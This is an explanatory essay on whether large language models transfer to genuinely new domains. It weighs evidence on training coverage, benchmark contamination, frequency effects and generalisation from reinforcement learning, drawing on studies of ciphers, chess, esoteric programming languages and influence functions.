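# How Far Large Language Models Transfer to Genuinely New Domains

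## What it means for a domain to be new to a language model

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict how text continues. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models, and a single model can often do good work in medicine, law, chemistry and verse. Its training text covers these fields too, so it is hard to tell how much of that skill it would have without that text. The obvious test is to try the model in a domain that is new to it, but it is far from clear what would count as new.

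### How developers build and use a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes developing a model as a series of stages. In *pretraining*, the model goes through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, the *weights*, when it predicts wrongly. The result is a *base model*, which has learned a lot but is a poor assistant. The next stage, *post-training*, includes further training on worked examples and *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good outcomes. A computer can often check the outcome in mathematics and programming, so developers can run RL on huge numbers of tasks without people marking the answers. This kind of training also produces *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

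After that the weights normally stay fixed, but a user can still supply something new in the prompt, such as a rulebook or three solved examples. Learning a task this way is called *in-context learning*. People also seldom use a model without a *harness*, the software around it that sets which tools it can call, what it keeps in memory and what input it receives at each step.

A topic missing from pretraining may therefore still appear in the RL tasks, and a rule missing from both may be in the prompt.

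### Inside and outside the training distribution

Statisticians treat a dataset as a sample from a *distribution*, which determines how often each kind of item appears. The training distribution is the one the training data came from. A test is *out-of-distribution* when its items come from a different distribution.

Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) formalise this in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*. Let x be an input and y the right output. The probability of the pair is p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x), where p(x) is how common the input is and p(y|x) is how likely that output is given the input. Either factor can change between training and test. If only p(x) changes, the task is the same but the inputs are unfamiliar, as when a translation system trained on polished prose has to translate forum posts. If only p(y|x) changes, the same input calls for a different output.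 For example, "It doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. The most extreme case is when both factors change.

An item can be unseen without being out-of-distribution. For decades, the standard test in machine learning was to shuffle a dataset and hold part of it back, so the test items were not in the training data but came from the same distribution.

An experimenter can create a real distribution shift for a small model. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a miniature model on simple stories written by GPT-4. The stories contained essentially no typing errors, so misspelled words were out-of-distribution by construction. They started with a small model because, they note, true out-of-distribution data is hard to define for a model with massive pretraining. Frontier developers collect text from across the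 internet, which contains something similar to almost anything a tester thinks of.

Developers disclose little about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated the openness of 13 companies on a 100-point scale. The average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before, and training data was among the topics companies were least open about. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Hupkes and colleagues use the term *assumed shift* for cases where researchers believe that a test differs from the training data but cannot check. Nearly everything outsiders conclude about frontier models in new domains depends on this assumption.

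Searching the public web instead helps only a little. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes how Aerni and colleagues compared the output of chat models with a 10-terabyte snapshot of the web. Under ordinary prompts, up to 15% of a model's output consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared in the snapshot. This is a lower bound because the snapshot only approximates the real training corpus. For the same reason, failing to find a test problem on the web is weak evidence that it was absent from a model's training data.

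According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a benchmark fixes a distribution over prompt formats, scoring rules and judges as well as over subject matter. A benchmark can therefore present familiar content in an unfamiliar format.

### Three degrees of novelty

Since "new" and "not new" are too crude, it helps to have some cases. Here are three tasks.

- **A new instance.** Find two positive numbers that differ by 7 and multiply to 78. Perhaps nobody has published this exact problem, but the corpus must hold thousands like it, and any algebra textbook gives the method. (The numbers are 6 and 13.)
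- **A new combination.** Find the shortest route across a city, never taking two roads in a row whose names begin with the same letter. Shortest-route algorithms are standard material and the constraint is easy to understand, but the pairing is odd. The textbook method still works if the solver splits each junction into copies, one for each letter that the last road could have begun with. Someone has to notice that.
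- **A new domain.** Write a program in Whitespace, a real programming language in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks carry meaning. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, counted 125 public code repositories on GitHub with the Whitespace tag in May 2026, against 684,596 for Python.

A domain is new to a language model if the training data barely covers its rules or content. The boundary is not sharp. Whitespace, for example, shares loops and arithmetic with other programming languages, and its documentation is freely available online. Some overlap with the training data is necessary, since without it neither a person nor a machine would have anything to transfer.

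François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, drew a related distinction in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, though he classified what systems can do rather than what tasks are like. *Local generalization* is handling new examples of a known task after dense practice on it, as when an image classifier recognizes cats in new photographs. *Broad generalization* is handling a whole category of related tasks, including situations the developers did not foresee, as a household robot would if it could make coffee in any stranger's kitchen. *Extreme generalization* is handling entirely new tasks, across an open-ended range of domains, that share only abstract features with earlier ones. The algebra problem calls for local generalization. Whitespace calls for something broader, though probably not extreme, since it is still a programming language.

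Chollet also asked *to whom* a situation has to be new. It can be new to the system alone or, on the stricter reading he called developer-aware generalization, to both the system and its developer. The stricter reading matters because developers who see a type of task coming can write rules for it or train on a vast supply of examples, and a high score then reflects their preparation. This has become pressing with RL, because every problem in an exam can be new to the model even though its developer has spent months generating practice problems of exactly that type.

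### Establishing novelty without the corpus

One approach is to keep the test secret. FrontierMath, for example, consists of unpublished mathematics problems written by experts. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that the problems in any such fixed set may enter training corpora over time. Having a trusted third party run the tests protects the problems better but, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), creates serious bottlenecks.

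Keeping a test set private also hides only its specific items, not the type of task. If a public practice set closely resembles the private one, a developer can have a model generate millions more tasks of the same type, check the solutions automatically and train on them. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation says it believes something like this happened to the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks, deliberately or not. In one test, the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the number 3 with green and 6 with magenta, which is the benchmark's colour code, although the prompt had not mentioned it. This is good evidence that the training material included ARC-AGI data, but much weaker evidence that it included mass-produced practice tasks.

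Testers can also use release dates to choose problems that are new to a model. LiveCodeBench keeps collecting new problems from programming-contest sites, so testers can use those released after a model's training cutoff. But only the developer declares the cutoff, and *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) stresses that outsiders cannot verify it and that later training and web retrieval blur it. Some researchers look for a drop in scores at the cutoff as a sign that earlier problems had leaked, but the absence of a drop is weak evidence that nothing leaked. *Test of Time* (2025) used a language model to write questions from papers that were provably in the training data, and scores on those questions showed no decline after the cutoff. A recent date also guarantees only a new instance, which may be an older problem with different numbers.

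Researchers can also estimate how familiar a domain is by counting public examples. Sharma and Chopra used repository tags. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, called a position familiar if it occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For an intermediate group, they played ten random moves for each side and kept only positions missing from the database. For the unfamiliar group, they placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random, within the rules. Such counts cover only public data, so they miss tasks that a company generates privately for RL. Sharma and Chopra reply that nobody has a commercial reason to train on useless languages, which is plausible for the period before their benchmark came out. A published benchmark gives companies a reason, though Sharma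 and Chopra plan to add private problems and rotate in further languages.

As a last resort, researchers can make up the rules of a domain. For ARC-AGI-3, an in-house studio designed small game-like environments that no player had seen. The designers considered two environments too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Inventing environments gives the best protection against plain recall, since there is nothing to recall, but it doesn't establish how new they are. The studio built them from ordinary notions such as symmetry, gravity and colliding objects, so an invented game may be a new combination of familiar ideas rather than a new domain. The length test also can't compare the environments with a model's undisclosed training data, only with one another.

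These methods can detect contamination but, as *Benchmark Contamination* notes, cannot rule it out.

### When a low score is not failed transfer

Even when a task is new to a model, the model may fail at it for some other reason, and the most common alternative explanation is difficulty. Scattered chess positions are unfamiliar, but they also differ from normal ones in material and tactics, and Pleiss and colleagues admit that they cannot fully separate unfamiliarity from difficulty. They therefore put more weight on illegal moves, since the rules are the same in every position. In March 2026, with reasoning at its lowest setting, Gemini 3 Flash proposed illegal moves in 0.2% of familiar positions and 51.6% of scattered ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 2.2% and 72.0%.

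This measure is better but still imperfect. Legal moves may be harder to find on a board where the kings are exposed. The study also counted answers in malformed notation as illegal, and these made up 14.4% of all Claude's answers and nearly half of its illegal moves. The overall pattern held when the researchers scored a second notation that each model had supplied, but they did not test another way of describing the board to the models.

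An unfamiliar format can lower a model's accuracy even when the content is familiar. Suresh and colleagues put single-character typos into 5% of the words in the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, without changing the subject matter. The accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, fell from 91.26% to 86.45%. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, it fell from 66.7% to 51.01%.

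A related worry is *tokenization*. Before a model processes text, software cuts it into chunks called tokens, and a scheme that suits English may split other text badly. Whitespace is an obvious case to check, and Sharma and Chopra found that current tokenizers keep spaces, tabs and line breaks distinct and can reproduce a working program exactly. They also gave the models the same 80 problems in Python, and the best models solved all of them, so the algorithms were not the obstacle. The remaining explanation is that the languages are awkward by design. Sharma and Chopra answer that models can handle olympiad mathematics, so difficulty alone should not make them fail. This is not very convincing, because olympiad problems are hard in quite a different way. They concede that a causal claim would need an invented language of matched complexity, with control over how much of it each model trained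 on. Only someone who trains the models can run that experiment.

The conclusion also depends on whether losses are compared by difference or by ratio. Pleiss and colleagues measured how much each chess move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, up to a maximum of 1,000. When they let GPT-5 reason for longer, its average loss fell from roughly 850 to 299 in unfamiliar, scattered positions and from about 51 to 12 in familiar ones. The reduction was far larger in the unfamiliar positions, but the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar losses grew from about 16 to about 25. The researchers prefer the ratio and infer that reasoning mainly amplifies memorization. Someone who preferred the difference could take the same numbers as evidence that reasoning helps most where the model can't rely on memorization.

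### What depends on the answer

Developers have recently focused much of their effort on fields where a computer can check the work, especially mathematics and programming. ARC Prize Foundation holds that reasoning models can automate any domain that the base model knows enough about and that gives exact feedback on what is correct. It infers that the models remain tied to what they trained on. If that is right, progress in coding will stay mostly in coding, and other fields will improve only once someone pays for the data and the checking. If training on code instead teaches planning and error correction that work elsewhere, models will also improve in fields nobody trained them for, quite possibly before anyone thinks to test them there.

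## The case that breadth reflects what was in the training data

On the coverage view, language models are broad because their training data is broad. A model answers a new question by drawing on similar ones from training, and it looks general because the data contains something similar to almost anything people ask. In the same way, someone who measures the tide every ten minutes throughout January can draw a smooth curve through the points and accurately read off the height at 3:17 on the 12th. This is *interpolation*, or estimating between known points. The curve is no use for predicting tides in June, because it doesn't account for the moon or the sun. Someone who asked only about January wouldn't discover this, and might conclude that whoever drew the curve had worked out what causes tides.

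### Sutskever and Marcus

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, holds something close to this view. In Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was puzzled that models do well on very hard tests and still make silly mistakes. For example, a model fixes a bug that a user points out but introduces a second, then brings back the first when the user points out the second.

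Sutskever's explanation starts with the choice of training data. In pretraining, nobody had to choose because developers used everything. In RL, staff have to decide which tasks to build, and Sutskever suspects that they base them on the tests they want to do well on, perhaps without meaning to. If training also carries over poorly, a model will do very well on those tests and disappoint elsewhere. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student "but even more", because developers collect every competition problem there is and then generate variations.

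Patel put the coverage view to Sutskever, asking whether pretraining might simply be those 10,000 hours for free, with a huge amount of data and not much generalization. Sutskever neither accepted nor rejected the idea. He replied that it is very hard to work out how a model relies on its pretraining data, and that any mistake might come from something that happened to have less "support" there. The coverage view is weak on this point because, while the training data stays secret, an advocate can blame thin coverage for any failure and credit hidden coverage for any success.

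Sutskever's comparison with people rests mostly on mathematics and programming. He argued that evolution may have prepared people for seeing and walking, but that mathematics and programming are too recent for that, so people who learn them quickly and reliably probably just have a better way of learning than models do. He thinks machines could have it too. He called the gap between people and models "super obvious" but offered no measurements. He also has a stake in the matter, since his company has raised $3 billion and is pursuing a different approach from its competitors. Even if models generalize much worse than people, they could still generalize a fair amount.

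Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticized language models for years, puts more weight on how they perform outside the training distribution. In 2022 he debated this with the blogger Scott Alexander, who had noticed that new models soon stopped making most of the errors Marcus had listed. *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, published on Astral Codex Ten, quotes Marcus's reply. He granted that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. If the coverage view is correct, both were partly right, because more data would fix the listed errors without removing their cause.

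Marcus was no more impressed by reasoning models. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, he wrote in *GPT 5 overdue overhyped and underwhelming* that within hours people were posting "the usual ridiculous errors". The blog Daily Planet relayed his argument, based on an Apple paper, that better reasoning had not overcome distribution shift. That December, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he thought language models would probably never deliver the revolution their developers had promised.

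In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of invented games, and 99% with a different harness. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found the model impressive and noted that multiple reports suggested a genuine advance. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the games test, among other abilities, turning raw observations into a model that predicts what will happen next. Astra did this by writing compact notes on the objects and controls in each game. Marcus felt vindicated because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs such *symbolic world models*, explicit descriptions that a system can manipulate much as people manipulate algebra. But nobody yet knew how robust the ability was, which he called "THE key question". He expected Astra to do best where answers are easy to verify and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended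 real-world tasks.

In a post he labelled very tentative, Marcus accepts that a language model can, to some extent, build a working description of a game it has never seen. It is hard to call that interpolation without stretching the word's meaning. His case is now narrower than before, and his remaining doubt is about how far the ability reaches.

### Common and rare material

The coverage view depends on measuring how close a question is to the training data. Questions don't fall in a natural order like the hours in January, so researchers have mostly counted how often a question's parts occur in the data. If models interpolate, they should do better on common material than on rare material, even when the same procedure solves both. Most of the classic evidence for this is from before 2025 and concerns models that developers have long since replaced.

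Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, studied GPT-J, a small model whose training corpus is public. They gave it two solved examples and asked it to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. They then counted how often each number below 100 appears in the corpus. Accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on the most common tenth of these numbers than on the rarest tenth. The model was over 20 points better at multiplying by 24 than by 23. Even the rare numbers appear in the corpus millions of times.

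For addition, the gap was only 16.8 points. It vanished for converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero to the number. Given eight examples, GPT-J got 99.6% of these conversions right. So frequency mattered least where the procedure was easiest, which fits a model that falls back on familiar patterns when it can't carry out the steps. Razeghi and colleagues don't claim that frequency causes the gap. Common numbers also tend to be small or round, which can make the arithmetic easier, as with multiplying by 20 instead of 23.

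McCoy, Yao and colleagues got around this problem with ciphers in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and decoding moves it back. The method is the same whatever the number. But a shift of 13 is about 60 times as common online as a shift of 2, because people on internet forums often use it to hide spoilers. GPT-4 was much better at the shift of 13. Given a message with a shift of 12 that meant "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

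That wrong answer is good English, which turned out to be typical. McCoy and colleagues took sentences from news articles, replaced some of the words with unlikely ones, and shuffled the words of the altered sentences to produce nonsense. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences but 13% of the shuffled ones. In a separate test it spelled 99.9% of the words correctly, so the researchers could rule out that it failed because it didn't know how to spell them.

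They explain the pattern with Bayes' rule. For a given input, the best output is the one that maximizes

P(input | output) · P(output).

The first factor is how well the output fits the coded message, and the second is how likely the output is as a piece of text. Only one decoding fits, so a perfect estimate of fit would be enough to identify it. But a model's estimate is imperfect and leaves some probability on wrong decodings, so the second factor favours whichever candidate reads most like ordinary English. McCoy and colleagues claim only that training pushes a model towards this behaviour, not that the model literally carries out the calculation.

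### The price of another ten points

The best-known numerical version of the frequency argument comes from models that connect images with text. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, drew up a list of 4,029 concepts from standard tests, such as species of fish and models of aircraft. They counted the training examples in which both the picture and its caption contained each concept, and compared the counts with the accuracy of CLIP models, which match pictures to descriptions. The relation was roughly

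accuracy = a + b · log₁₀(f),

where f is the number of training examples, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and its data. Each tenfold increase in examples adds b points. To gain d points, a developer has to multiply the examples by 10^(d/b).

The following figures are for one model design, ViT-B-16, trained separately on CC-3M (about 3 million image-caption pairs) and LAION-400M (about 400 million).

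| Training examples of the concept | Accuracy, small dataset | Accuracy, large dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None found | 4.3% | 51.8% |
| 1–10 | 12.0% | 52.1% |
| 10–100 | 17.2% | 57.1% |
| 100–1,000 | 27.5% | 61.3% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 39.2% | 70.7% |

With the large dataset, accuracy rises from 52.1% to 70.7% over three tenfold steps, so b is about 6.2. Gaining one more point then takes about 45% more examples, and gaining ten takes about 41 times as many, since 10^(10/6.2) is about 41. A developer who starts with 1,000 pictures of a rare bird needs about 41,000 to gain ten points and about 1.7 million to gain another ten. These estimates are rough because the steps in the table are uneven and 1.7 million is well beyond the table's range. But they show why advocates of the coverage view doubt that collecting more data of every kind will ever be enough to handle rare cases.

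The relation held when Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training images most similar to one of the test sets. The top row of the table fits the coverage view less well. A model trained on the large dataset recognized concepts with no matching examples more often than a model trained on the small dataset recognized concepts with thousands. The formula can't account for this, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The counts may be wrong, since the search misses some examples, and the researchers left these concepts out of their main analysis for that reason. The unmatched concepts also differ between the two datasets. Even so, training on many other things seems to have helped.

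Counting what is already in a corpus can't show that frequency causes accuracy. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (May 2026) comes closer because it controlled the frequency, adding examples of special tasks to the pretraining data of OLMo, an open language model, at set rates. One task was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Larger models learned the tasks even when examples were rare, and smaller ones did not. This supports the coverage view in that a model needs examples, but how many it needs depends on its size. Old measurements of b are therefore a poor guide to how many more examples a much larger model needs to gain a point of accuracy.

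### Frequency effects in reasoning models

GPT-J and GPT-4 mostly had to answer these questions straight away. A reasoning model can write out the alphabet and shift the letters one at a time, which should make familiarity matter less. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The model did about equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks. For example, it scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters.

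This was partly because the tasks had become too easy to show a difference. When the researchers made every word in a list begin with *i*, o1-preview was noticeably better at sorting alphabetically than in reverse. It also used far more tokens on some rare versions of tasks, even where its accuracy was the same. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers still depended on how likely the answer was, ranging from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

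A gap of 45 points is large, but it comes from a September 2024 model. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reported a similar weakness in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. R1 could decode a shift cipher, although it often expressed doubt about its answer because the output did not "make sense in English". When the researchers asked it to encode a short text as "udnler coptzh", it got the intermediate steps right but got the final string wrong in all five attempts, usually by swapping two letters. This example covers only one prompt, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

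More recent studies measure other kinds of task. In the chess study by Pleiss and colleagues, models proposed far more illegal moves in scattered positions than in familiar ones, though with reasoning at its lowest setting. Frequency also still matters for facts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) examines subjects on which there are two verified but conflicting accounts, and uses the number of web documents behind each account to estimate how common it is in the training data. When the more popular account was one standard deviation more common, the rate at which models recalled only one of the two was 14.18 points higher. The effect is clear, but facts are the easiest case for the coverage view, because a model cannot use reasoning to produce an account of an event that is absent from its training data.

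*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (October 2026) reports that reasoning models are nearly perfect when everyday reasoning agrees with textbook logic, and much worse when the two diverge. For example, if someone says, "You can borrow the car if you fill the tank," most listeners conclude that they can't have the car without filling the tank, but textbook logic doesn't permit that step. The internet presumably contains far more everyday reasoning than formal logic, so frequency in pretraining should favour the everyday kind. One possible explanation is that post-training rewards formal correctness. If so, the coverage view has to include reinforcement learning tasks as well as text, and outsiders know even less about those tasks than about the text.

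### Familiarity as a bias

McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks are harder than others for a language model, and they say explicitly that they are not claiming models can't do the harder ones. This distinction matters because a model can have a general procedure and still lean towards familiar answers.

Suppose the correct decoding of a message is a jumble of words, and a wrong decoding is a fluent sentence that a model rates 1,000 times more likely as English text. If the model's use of the cipher makes the correct decoding fit the message only 100 times better, Bayes' rule favors the fluent sentence by 10 to 1. If a second model uses the cipher more accurately, so that the correct decoding fits 100,000 times better, the rule favors the correct decoding by 100 to 1. Both models have the same bias toward fluent English, but only the first gets the answer wrong.

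The low scores can also count as evidence that GPT-4 was following a procedure. It decoded 13% of the sentences of shuffled words. Nobody could decode such a sentence by guessing, and GPT-4 could not have recalled these from its training data, because the researchers had just made them up. It must have been doing something like shifting letters, however unreliably. Razeghi and colleagues set a stricter standard, on which a model that had really learned to reason should not do significantly worse with less common numbers. Adults who have learned to multiply would often fail this standard, since most of them are quicker and more accurate at 20 × 15 than at 23 × 17.

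A defender of the coverage view can accept all this and reply that the model could have learned the procedure from its training data, since shift ciphers are popular and many web pages explain them step by step. A model that applies the method to new sentences has handled a new instance of a known task, which the view allows. The same goes for multiplying by 23. These experiments compare common with rare material inside fields that the training data covers well, so they are good evidence that models rely on familiarity. They are much weaker evidence about a field the data barely covers, because the reader has to extend the trend past the last measurement.

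### Progress one domain at a time

If the coverage view is right, models improve in a domain when someone collects data for it and builds *graders*, the programs or judges that score a model's attempts, and they improve only a little in neighbouring domains and hardly at all in distant ones. Progress should therefore be fastest where developers spend the most money and where answers are easiest to check. Models should become superb at programming contests, where a computer can check the code by running it, well before they become good at deciding how to improve a large codebase, which is partly a matter of taste. Patel raised this example and described two responses. Developers can keep adding training environments until they cover application design as well, or they can look for a method that lets a model learn from one environment and improve at something else. On the coverage view, they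 have so far relied on the first.

Progress could still be fast if a model's breadth depends on what its training covered. A company that can build hundreds of environments a year could make a model very broad even if nothing transferred between them. Most customers would never notice the lack of transfer, because companies build environments for the work customers pay for. It would show up in work that nobody had prepared the model for. If new models improved at such work about as fast as they do at programming, that would be strong evidence against the coverage view, provided that the developers had not trained on that work.

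If the logarithmic relation also holds for skills in language models, it would make progress even more uneven. Each further ten points would take about 41 times as many examples, so a field would need a practically unlimited supply of them to keep improving. Mathematics and programming have such a supply, but wedding speeches don't, because someone has to listen to each one and judge its quality.

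## The case that models learn general skills that carry over

On the general-skill view, training on varied data produces skills that also work in domains the model hasn't trained on. For example, a model that learns to debug programs learns to keep track of what it has already established and to notice when one change spoils something else. Both skills should help it write a wedding speech, so it could get better at speeches without anyone grading thousands of them. People who hold this view accept that models need a great deal of data, but deny that it has to come from every field in which the model will be useful.

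### Why a model would learn procedures

The main argument starts from the fact that models are too small to store all their training text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings of tokens, which have no patterns and can be predicted only by memorizing them. As the researchers supplied more strings, the amount memorized levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights can hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a real model of that size, which they say was trained on about 7 terabytes of text, nearly 2,000 times as much. Text compresses well because it is repetitive, but not by a factor of 2,000.

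Multiplication shows what a model gains by learning a method instead of memorizing answers. A table of the products of all pairs of three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries of about 20 bits each, which would fill about 4.5 million weights. For four-digit numbers, the table would fill over 600 million weights. The method taught in schools needs only the products of single digits and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length. A model with many other things to store will therefore predict more text correctly if it learns the method, and it can then multiply pairs of numbers that are never multiplied in its training data.

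Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, extends this argument from arithmetic to ideas. In Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, an interview from the time of GPT-4, he said that language models look for common structure because it lets them encode things more efficiently. His example was that GPT-4 could explain how a compost heap is like an atom bomb. A hotter heap generates heat faster, and a bomb with more neutrons produces neutrons faster, so both are chain reactions. Hinton believes the model used this shared idea to compress information about each. However, somebody may already have made the comparison online.

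Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text. The models memorized individual passages until the dataset outgrew their capacity. With still larger datasets, they retained less about individual passages and predicted unseen ones better. The researchers suggest this may be because a model without room to store examples separately has to share information between them. But the unseen passages came from the same collection of web pages as the training text, so the models were generalizing within the training distribution.

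The argument has a gap, because a shortage of space explains why a model would learn procedures but not why it would learn any that are more general than its training text requires. For a skill to carry over, the new domain also has to share structure with the old ones. People who think most intellectual work draws on the same few abilities will easily believe that new domains do.

### Amodei's comparison with GPT-2

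Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects models to generalize more and more as developers broaden RL training, because he thinks pretraining followed the same pattern. In Patel's *Dario Amodei*, an interview from February 2026, he recalled that GPT-1 had trained on a narrow range of text, mostly fan fiction as he remembered it, and that getting better at predicting that text did little to help with other kinds. He said generalization began only with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on a broad scrape of the internet. In RL, developers started with mathematics competitions, then added code, and are now adding many other tasks.

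Patel asked why companies were building RL environments to teach models to use particular products, such as Slack, if models could soon learn as they worked. Amodei, speaking only for his own company, said the aim was not to teach every skill, just as nobody had tried to show a model every possible combination of words in pretraining. He remembered giving an early model a list of house sizes and prices. The model continued the pattern, in effect performing a rough linear regression, although it had "never seen that exact thing before".

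The history fits the coverage view about equally well. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on many kinds of text, so even someone who doubted transfer would expect it to handle many kinds. The house prices are better evidence, but a model that has never seen that exact list may still have seen many other lists of house prices.

Amodei's more important claim is that models already generalize substantially from tasks whose answers can be checked to tasks whose answers can't easily be checked, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He was replying to Patel's suggestion that his emphasis on checkable tasks showed a lack of faith in generalization, and he allowed that models might generalize this way only partly. Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, likewise said in Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that generalization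 from RL already happens in practice. He said it could stall, leaving models extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark and disappointing elsewhere, but he thought this unlikely. The commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* judged Amodei mostly right, adding that models often work well outside the training distribution, "albeit less well".

Neither Amodei nor Millidge gave measurements, and both run companies that benefit if they are right. But unlike outside critics, they know what data their models were trained on.

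Amodei also concedes that models need trillions of tokens while people learn from far fewer words, which he calls a genuine puzzle. He guesses that pretraining falls somewhere between human learning and human evolution, because a model starts with random weights while a brain starts with a great deal of structure. One difficulty with this kind of answer, which Sutskever had already raised, is that evolution can hardly have prepared people for programming.

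### Which documents a model draws on

If models learn procedures, it should be possible to see this in the documents that shape their answers. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for it using *influence functions*. These estimate how an answer would change if a particular document counted for slightly more in training. Retraining a large model once for each document would be hopelessly expensive, so the method approximates the result with calculus. The influence of a document x is

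I(x) = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(x).

The term ∇L(x) measures how changing each weight would affect the model's error in predicting the document, and ∇f measures how it would affect the likelihood of the answer. H describes how the error on the whole training set curves around the final weights. Roughly speaking, dividing ∇L(x) by H estimates how far the weights would move if training put more emphasis on the document. A high score means that this movement would make the answer more likely.

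Ruis and colleagues studied two of Cohere's language models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They scored 5 million pretraining documents for their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The factual questions covered facts such as the height of the tallest mountain. The reasoning questions covered simple mathematics, namely two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations.

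The models drew on different documents for factual and reasoning questions. The researchers searched the 500 most influential documents for each question and found the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. A partial search outside the top 500 found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so the low figures weren't due to a lack of answers in the sample. For slope questions, the influential documents often explained the method. For the larger model, the top 100 documents for every slope question included at least one that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation.

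A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. Factual questions mostly showed no such correlation, and neither did control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning. The models therefore seem to have learned a method from documents that explain or apply it, rather than looked up stored answers.

The sample was a small part of the training data, so the models could have relied on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for problems as simple as subtracting and multiplying small numbers. Their analysis also left out the models' later training on worked examples.

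More important for transfer, the correlations mostly held only within each task. A page that helped with slopes did not generally help with linear equations. These procedures are about as general as a chapter in a school textbook, which is consistent with the coverage view because the training data included such material. Code may be an exception, since it was unusually common among the influential documents for all three kinds of problem. This led the researchers to ask whether models can learn several tasks from one type of data. But code was also unusually common among the documents that made the models' answers less likely.

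### Learning a rule when a shortcut would do

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) tests whether varied data makes a model learn an abstract rule. Li and Webb trained their models from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in the data.

Each problem gives one example of a pattern and the start of a second example of it. Li and Webb used arbitrary tokens, but words make the task easier to follow. Under the ABA rule, the third word repeats the first, so the right continuation of "cup tree cup lamp fish" is "lamp". Under the ABB rule, the third word repeats the second, so "cup tree tree lamp fish" continues with "fish".

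Li and Webb then introduced a shortcut by giving a share of the tokens a fixed role, so that each of these appeared only as A or only as B in training. If every token has a fixed role, a model doesn't need to compare tokens. It can remember that "cup" is always A, see it in third place, conclude that the rule is ABA, and answer with the fourth token. At test time, Li and Webb swapped the roles, which would cause errors in a model that relied on the shortcut but not in one that had learned the rule.

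Models trained on a vocabulary of 100 tokens, each with a fixed role, were almost perfect on ordinary tests but failed when the roles were swapped. With the same vocabulary, models did well on the swapped test if no token had a fixed role in training, and models with larger vocabularies did well even if every token had one. This fits the argument about space, because the shortcut requires a model to store the role of every token, while comparing the third word with the first two is no harder with a larger vocabulary.

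Li and Webb also measured the average difference in the models' internal activity between ABA and ABB examples, then added it while a model was working on the opposite kind. If the model represents the rule separately from the words, its answer should switch. When a model had just become accurate, its answer switched in 5% of trials with 100 tokens and two rules, and in 95% with ten rules. A simpler network without the attention mechanism that language models use also learned the rule, so they attribute the result mainly to the variety of the data.

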